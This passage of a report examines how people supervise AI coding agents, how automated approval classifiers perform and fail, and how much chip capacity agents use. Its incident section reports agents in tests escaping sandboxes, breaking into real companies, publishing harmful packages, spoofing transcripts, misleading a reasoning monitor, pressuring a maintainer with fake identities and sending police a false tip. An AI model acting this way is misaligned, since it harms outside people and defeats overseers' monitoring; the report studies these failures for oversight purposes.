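Part of the gap comes from the way people estimate time. Naam notes that an expert may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers take, and OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well. That alone could explain much of the twelvefold difference at 50%. The 80% point is also very sensitive to bad requests. If one task in ten were impossible, the 50% point of a model with GPT-5's slope would shrink by a factor of about 1.3 and its 80% point by about 2.3. But Naam's OpenAI figure is already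 adjusted for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and the large difference that remains probably reflects real weaknesses on messy work.

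## How much supervision people keep

METR measures time horizons in tests where nobody helps or interferes with the agent. At work, somebody is usually responsible for an agent, and how much it does alone depends on how that person supervises it.

### Forms of supervision

In the most direct form of supervision, the user must approve every tool call that could change something before the harness runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file write and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. If repairing the web shop's checkout requires 100 approvals and the owner spends ten seconds on each, they take about 17 minutes in total, and the gaps between requests are too short for other work. The owner can also miss harm that builds up over several steps that each look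 fine alone.

Approving a plan takes a few minutes at the start, and people seem to read plans more critically than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the owner might approve "refund everyone who paid too much" without learning that the agent will match customers by surname.

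A user can instead let the agent run, watch its log and interrupt when something looks wrong. This requires attention for as long as the agent runs. It works when an agent goes wrong gradually, over several minutes, but it is little use against a single bad action. A refund, for example, may go out before the user has read the log entry.

With automated approval, a program decides whether each tool call may go ahead. The program is usually a second language model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous. This takes almost none of the user's time, but the second model needs additional computing power and may be wrong about what the user wanted.

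Finally, the user can review the work afterwards. Review takes longer the more work there is, so one person running several agents soon has a backlog. Osmani warns against "summary substitution", where a busy reviewer reads the agent's summary instead of the changes, test results and logs. Review also comes too late to prevent harm, and works only if the user finds the mistake soon and can still undo it.

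### What people did in early 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides much of the public evidence on how people supervise agents. The researchers studied whole Claude Code sessions, from the user's first request to the end, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude models. The API calls came from a much wider range of agents, but the researchers could not link them into sessions. Claude itself labelled these calls for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

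In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

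Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and intervening. That is reasonable, but part of the rise in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to object. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

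Claude Code started some of the supervision itself by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in another 11% it asked for confirmation before acting.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions. The share of calls with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones.

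These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, as classified by its own model, Claude. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimate could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test. An agent that makes hundreds of calls also counts for far more in the sample than one that makes three.

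### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". None of its three pieces of evidence is conclusive.

The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have brought larger jobs, and Anthropic was improving the product all the time. The length of a turn also doesn't measure how good the work was.

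Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These changes would be expected if people had been supervising too closely, but also if the agent improved during those months and people relaxed as it did. In the second case, there may have been no unused autonomy at the start.

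Anthropic also compares METR's time horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The five hours are how long the tasks would take a person. An agent working seven times as fast would need about 42 minutes, so the gap might disappear for the longest turns. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unattended work.

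The overhang is plausible for short, routine jobs with good tests, where approving each step adds little. To measure it, researchers would have to give similar users agents with different amounts of autonomy and compare the quality of the finished work.

In later data, people set the goal but left most of the steps to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which command to run. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Experts in the subject of the task got about 12 actions from a prompt and novices about five, so the people best able to check the work also delegated more of it.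 The sample excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much agents do alone.

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual steps. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer).

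### Approval fatigue

People stop reading requests that they nearly always grant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and a later count found 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to see what happens when a request is harmful.

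A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Owners might be more careful with their own shops than testers were with a practice project, since the testers risked nothing by approving a command. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

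Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which has a classifier approve actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature in which a separate reviewing agent gives the final approval.

According to Anthropic, auto mode has fixed rules that let the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without further checks. Most other actions, including running shell commands and starting subagents, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files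 and web pages. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. False alarms are rare enough to make this workable. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on a separate test, the full process let through 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone.

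In auto mode, no person approves an agent's steps, so the agent is more autonomous even where the mode also makes it safer. Auto mode also replaces human attention with computing power. Anthropic says it uses few extra tokens per tool call, and in August the company stopped charging individual and team users of Claude Code for them.

### What automated approval misses

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the vendor showed to the testers and missed the other 11%. Keeping the testers as a second check would hardly have helped, because they refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

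The classifier's miss rate varies widely on other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test with ambiguous requests. The other two results below come from Anthropic's own tests of an earlier version.

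| What the test contained | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks | 7%, down from 12% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for | 17% |
| 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous | 81% |

The classifier does well when the command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. If an owner writes "sort out the refunds", for example, it is unclear whether they have authorised 300 of them. In the test that Machine Heart reports, many risky changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to files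 inside the project.

None of these percentages is the miss rate in ordinary use. The 81% comes from scenarios chosen for their difficulty, and the 17% is based on so few cases that the true rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

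Anthropic compares auto mode with users who approve requests out of habit. The company admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every request, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through, and he worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An attacker can search for the classifier's weak points and keep trying until something works.

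Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, though, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models with permission checks off, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks, and the test can't measure how much protection auto mode added.

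Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could catch a harmful outside program that looks like a normal part of setting up a project. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. The web shop's agent, for example, would repair the checkout on a copy of the site, with no access to customer records or the payment system. This is safer because it doesn't depend on a person or classifier judging each action correctly, but the agent couldn't issue the refunds.

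### Agents that acted on outside systems

Limits on what agents can access protect people only if those limits hold. In 2026, agents repeatedly reached other people's real systems during tests, mostly while nobody was watching.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. METR then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. They appear to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so a person reviewing the incident could not trust the agents' logs without checking them.

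The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that began on July 23 and found three incidents by the next day. The models were attempting security exercises against fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

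In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The earliest of these runs was in April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

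Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

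Reading an agent's reasoning is one of the main ways to review its work. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads that reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents found in July. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

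The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests much faster. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through general security monitoring, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Some of the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

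All these tests ran without some of the safeguards on commercial products, and several gave agents tasks that were impossible or close to it. The results are therefore much more useful for judging review after a run than for estimating how often a customer's agent would misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, until the summer, the company had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts after the runs ended. Each run in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an agent could do a great deal before anyone looked.

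Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it added new controls. A classifier now checks for attempts to leave a test environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must keep agents off the internet by default, confirm that each exercise is solvable and monitor runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which an agent may find to be false. AISI is also introducing live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

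These changes came too late to prevent a set of milder cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Its models had submitted real forms, worked around restrictions and accessed paid data on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic did not find the submission until September 28, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

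Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also built new tools to detect and block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, these tools stopped all the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The test was easy because the developers already knew the cases.

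Most of what outsiders know about everyday supervision and its failures comes from the companies that make the agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR has since been able to examine Anthropic's transcripts and interview its staff, but only because Anthropic agreed.

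## The chip time an agent uses and how many agents can run

People who stop approving each step can run more agents at once, if there are enough chips. The chip time an agent needs for each step depends on the size of the model and, more than people might expect, on the length of the context.

### Reading and writing

A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the tokens in the context, which it can do all at once. For each token, it computes intermediate results that later tokens will need. The system stores these results in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, using the cache at each step.

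Different parts of the hardware limit how fast a model reads input and writes output. An AI chip stores the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and must load the parameters into the processor before calculating with them. When the model reads, the chip can use the parameters it loads on thousands of input tokens at once, so calculating usually takes longer than loading. When the model writes, the chip must load the parameters again for each new token, along with the KV cache for all the earlier tokens, and it does little arithmetic with either, so memory speed is usually the limit.

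In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI turns this into a rule. A stage takes as long as its calculation or its movement of data, whichever is longer:

*t* = max(*t*(calculation), *t*(data movement))

This simplification is reasonable because chips can calculate and move data at the same time, and one of the two often takes so much longer that adding the other would barely change the total time.

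### One model on one rack

Epoch AI applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each second, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data. *B* requests share the rack, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

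Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each parameter used requires a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs 64 billion operations and 8,000 tokens need 512 trillion, which take the rack 0.71 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the context, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. The trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and reading them from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds regardless of how many requests the rack processes together.

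To write 1,000 tokens, the rack has to read those 500 gigabytes 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds for the whole batch. It also has to read each request's own cache 1,000 times. The cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or roughly 300 megabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens, so reading it adds 0.5 milliseconds per request.

| Stage | Calculation | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per request | 0.9 ms for the batch |
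| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.3 or 0.5 ms per request | 868 ms for the batch, plus 0.5 ms per request |

One cell in the table has two values because Epoch AI is inconsistent. It first gives 0.3 milliseconds for a single token, although that figure makes sense only for all 1,000 tokens. It then uses 0.5 milliseconds in its combined formula.

That formula relies on a common trick. While memory is busy with one batch's writing, the idle arithmetic units can start reading the next batch. The time for a full cycle is therefore the larger of all the calculation and all the data movement, in milliseconds:

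*T* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

With 100 requests, the cycle takes 919 milliseconds and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 requests, the two terms are equal, at about 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more requests after that only makes each one take longer. If the calculation for writing takes 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5, the maximum output is about 770,000 tokens per second.

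Epoch AI's fuller model includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. With this model, Epoch AI puts the rack's output at 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. Real systems are slower. The 111 test runs to which Epoch AI fitted its model achieved about 65% of the rated calculation speed and 30% of the rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second.

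By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of GB200 chips and the faster GB300. At 400,000 tokens per second each, these racks could generate about 19 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI's total, which accounts for the faster chips, is 20 billion. Neither figure is a full worldwide total, because these racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Large batches reduce the chip time needed per token, but each user gets tokens more slowly. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that runs public speed tests, gives an example in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. An owner who wants an agent to write ten times as fast may therefore use 30 times as much chip time per token.

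### Why long contexts cost so much

Epoch AI finds that the same racks could generate 6 billion tokens per second if each request had 25,000 input tokens instead of 8,000. With 128,000 input tokens, which is closer to a long coding session, they could generate only 500 million per second, a fortieth of the rate at 8,000.

Most of the fall comes from attention. A context of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long, so the basic arithmetic for reading it takes 16 times as long, about 11 milliseconds. The model must also relate each token to 16 times as many tokens, so the time for attention grows 256-fold, from roughly 0.3 milliseconds to more than 75. The rack spends nearly 90 milliseconds reading before it can write the same 1,000 tokens. This rough scaling implies a drop of 60-fold or more, steeper than Epoch AI's, but it starts from heavily rounded figures.

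Long contexts also fill the memory. A KV cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 gigabytes. Once the parameters are loaded, the rack has room for about 2,900 caches of that size, compared with about 41,000 caches for the short requests. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that this capacity limit is extremely important for agents and that the usual analysis misses it. A chip's arithmetic units and memory channels can both be underused because too few requests fit in memory.

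### Reusing the cache

The figure of 500 million is too pessimistic for most agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange in which the model processes the whole context. An agent's context at its fifty-first step is usually the context from its fiftieth step plus a tool result. If the system still has the KV cache, the model only has to process the new part.

For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded 393 Claude Code sessions by SemiAnalysis staff, replaced the text to protect privacy, and replayed the sessions on different chips with the original lengths and timing. In the runs with one large open model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Systems could typically take more than 95% of the input from the cache.

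Suppose the web shop's agent runs on Kimi K2.6 and repairs the discount code in 100 rounds of this typical size. If the model read its full context in every round, the repair would use about eight minutes of one chip's time, assuming the chip reached 65% of its rated speed. With 95% reuse, it would use about a minute, and memory speed would again be the main limit. A similar saving on the longest contexts would raise the worldwide total from 500 million tokens per second to a few billion.

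The saving depends on storing the cache while the agent waits for a tool. High-bandwidth memory is fast but small, so operators move idle caches to a server's ordinary memory or disks. Quilici and colleagues report that one system took 0.32 seconds to reload the cache for 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory, and about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Chips with more high-bandwidth memory can keep more of the cache there. On a server with Nvidia's B300 chips and 384 simultaneous sessions, 91% of the input was already cached in high-bandwidth memory. B200 chips have two-thirds as much of this memory. On a server with those chips and 196 sessions, 73% of the input was cached there and nearly 20% in ordinary memory.

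Operators can also lose the saving by routing an agent's next request to chips that don't hold its cache. In one badly matched setup, the system reused 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible, because a session of 300,000 tokens that went to the wrong chips had to start again. Each subagent also begins with a fresh context that no cache covers, and a burst of subagents can push the main agent's cache out of memory.

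These measurements come from programmers at one firm, and agents doing other kinds of work may reuse less. An agent that handles a separate short email each time has little to reuse, though its contexts also take much less chip time to read.

### The computers that run the tools

An agent's tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. When the web shop's agent tests its repair, a CPU runs the checkout code, and the AI chip works on other people's requests until the result arrives. An operator can therefore keep more agents open than its AI chips could serve at once, if there is room for their caches. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that its agent benchmark preserves these pauses, along with the bursts of subagents, because both affect how well a system keeps its chips busy.

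The pauses also limit how much time faster AI chips can save. If the shop's tests take half of the repair time, an infinitely fast model would only halve the total.

CPUs also prepare the work for the AI chips. They turn text into tokens, assign each request to chips and keep track of the caches. With agents, this work can itself become a bottleneck. Quilici and colleagues describe serving software that converted an agent's entire history into tokens at every turn. Converting only the changed part cut the average time from 185 milliseconds to 11.

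It is unclear whether CPUs are scarce enough to limit the number of agents. *Inference Inflection*, a short online digest of industry news, reports surging demand at Intel and links it partly to agents and partly to companies replacing servers they bought during the pandemic. This evidence is thin, and the estimates below count only AI chips.

### From tokens to workers

In principle it is easy to work out how many agents a set of chips can run:

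number of agents = tokens available per day ÷ tokens needed for one human workday of output

The result is a number of "digital workers", which measures how much human work the chips could do in a day, not the number of programs. One agent working round the clock at several times human speed would count as many workers.

In October 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) at Epoch AI made this calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They estimated the numerator in two ways.

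The first estimate starts from OpenAI's hardware. The company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day at full speed. Epoch AI assumed that chips serving customers reach between 5% and 30% of that, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

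The second method starts from customer use. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, including the model's hidden reasoning, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Other companies' products built on GPT-5 might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens needed to do a person's daily work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5 needed the same number to do a day's work, OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need far more tokens than a person. On METR's software tasks, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which scales to between 800,000 and 8 million for a full day. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of between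 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 750, so even the estimate's order of magnitude is doubtful. The estimate also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI stated that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include work that the model could not do however many tokens it used.

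### Counting brains instead

An older method divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, instead of counting tokens. A common guess is 10¹⁵ operations per second, though nobody can measure this directly. At that rate a brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24 hours, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of about 60 (seven million divided by 116,000), or 70 if the number of brains is rounded down to 100,000, as Epoch AI does. A 500-fold gap would fit an estimate of around 50 million workers. The estimate in the article's abstract is "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

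Even a 60-fold gap overstates the disagreement, because the token method compares a full day of machine output with an eight-hour human workday, while the brain method counts 24 hours of brain activity for each worker. If each worker needs eight hours, 10²⁵ operations are enough for about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to 20-fold. That estimate is just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so the methods still differ, but not by enough to say much about which is right. The brain method also assumes that software could use a chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, which is a very different question from how many tokens GPT-5 needs to fix a program.

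### The estimate for December 2025

OpenAI had more chips by December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference that year. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December would be about 870,000 for running models, 1.8 times the October estimate.

By this report's own calculation, not Epoch AI's, the estimate of 7 million workers rises to about 13 million if everything else stays the same, with an interval of roughly 700,000 to 550 million. This assumes that OpenAI's output grew in line with its chips, which is uncertain because part of the original estimate came from counting messages.

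Some of the inputs matter much more than others:

| Assumption | Range | Highest count ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents | 1.7 |
| Share of chips that run models | Half, or all if research stopped | 2 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Tokens for a human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

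The result depends most on the number of tokens in a workday. At 240,000 tokens, the December chips could support about 144 million workers. At 8 million tokens, they could support about 4 million. Better data on OpenAI's hardware would hardly narrow this range. It would be more useful to measure how many tokens agents need for ordinary jobs outside software, where evidence is scarce.

The table omits context length because Epoch AI's October method doesn't account for it, apart from a broad allowance for inefficiency. Epoch's later figures for Kimi K2.6 show how large the effect could be. At 2.7 million tokens per workday (19 trillion tokens divided among 7 million workers), the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could support about 640 million workers with short contexts, but only 16 million with contexts of 128,000 tokens and no cache reuse. Reusing the cache would recover much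 of the difference, so the number of tokens per workday is probably still the larger uncertainty for well-run systems.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents biases the estimate in the other direction. The unit treats a GB200 as two and a half H100s, but SemiAnalysis measured it at up to 55 times the performance of an H100 in some settings. In *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Mujtaba reports that the GB300 did about 20 times as well as Hopper, the H100's generation, on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of how many active agents a system can support. Epoch AI estimates that about two in five of OpenAI's recent chips at the end of 2025 belonged to the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, so 13 million may be too low.

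01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates a much lower total of 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. It assumes each worker produces 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day. That is almost the same as Epoch AI's implied figure, so the size of a workday explains little of the difference. But one of the post's three methods estimates how many workers the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, would pay for at current prices. This measures the work customers buy, which can be far less than the chips could do, particularly when companies use many of their chips for research.

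### Whose chips to count

These estimates concern AI that can do some human tasks. Forecasters also consider a future system that could do any job a person does remotely, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimate how many copies of it could run. They usually start with the chips used to train it, assuming its developer can use the same chips to run it afterwards.

Suppose a developer trains such a system in 2030 with 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. Its chips must then perform about 2.3 × 10²² operations per second. If one worker needs about 13 tokens per second, which is generous compared with human reading or typing, the number of workers depends almost entirely on how much each token costs:

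| Assumption about cost | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Operations per token grow in proportion to training, at GPT-3's ratio | About 8,000 |
| Each H100-equivalent writes 2.56 tokens per second, with 102 million of them | About 20 million |
| Each worker needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, like a brain | About 23 million |
| Each token costs the same as one of GPT-4's | About 6 billion |

The first assumption is hard to defend, because developers have found many ways to run large models efficiently. The last assumption is optimistic for a system far more capable than GPT-4. Every estimate except the one based on the brain also assumes that each of the system's tokens is worth as much as a human one. If the system needed 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, the 20 million in the second row would fall to 20,000.

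Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that estimates of how many agents can run may need to count more than one developer's chips. A company whose AI could do any remote job could earn revenue directly from rented chips, so it could outbid nearly everyone else for them and use the proceeds to rent more. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run such systems whichever company won. If someone leaked the model, people all over the world would run it.

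People who defend the narrower count usually argue that rivals would compete for the same chips, or that a government would keep the system on its own machines for security. Byrnes accepts that a cautious government or company might restrict the system this way, but expects that to last only a few months before others catch up. On competition, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because rivalry affects who controls the chips but doesn't reduce the number of AGIs running on them.

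The estimate of how many agents can run depends heavily on which chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, which suggests a world total of roughly 21 million H100-equivalents. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6 million of these, and OpenAI used about 8% of the world total. If every AI chip in the world ran models as OpenAI's chips do, the December estimate of 13 million workers would rise to about 300 million.

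Byrnes would also count ordinary personal computers, and thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second is a better guess for the brain. On that guess, the 21 million H100-equivalents alone would match about 400 million brains when running at full speed. But Byrnes expects AGI to be something other than a language model, so this figure is of little use for estimating how many of today's agents could run.

For the next year or two, the narrower count seems more useful for a company's own plans and the wider one for the effect on the economy. Neither predicts how many agents will run, because existing customers have contracts and developers want chips for research.

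### The same ability for less

All these counts assume the cost of a unit of work at one moment, but that cost is falling fast. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three and a quarter months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The fastest falls may partly reflect which level researchers chose to measure, since when only the most expensive model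 has an ability at first, its price drops sharply as soon as a small model acquires it.

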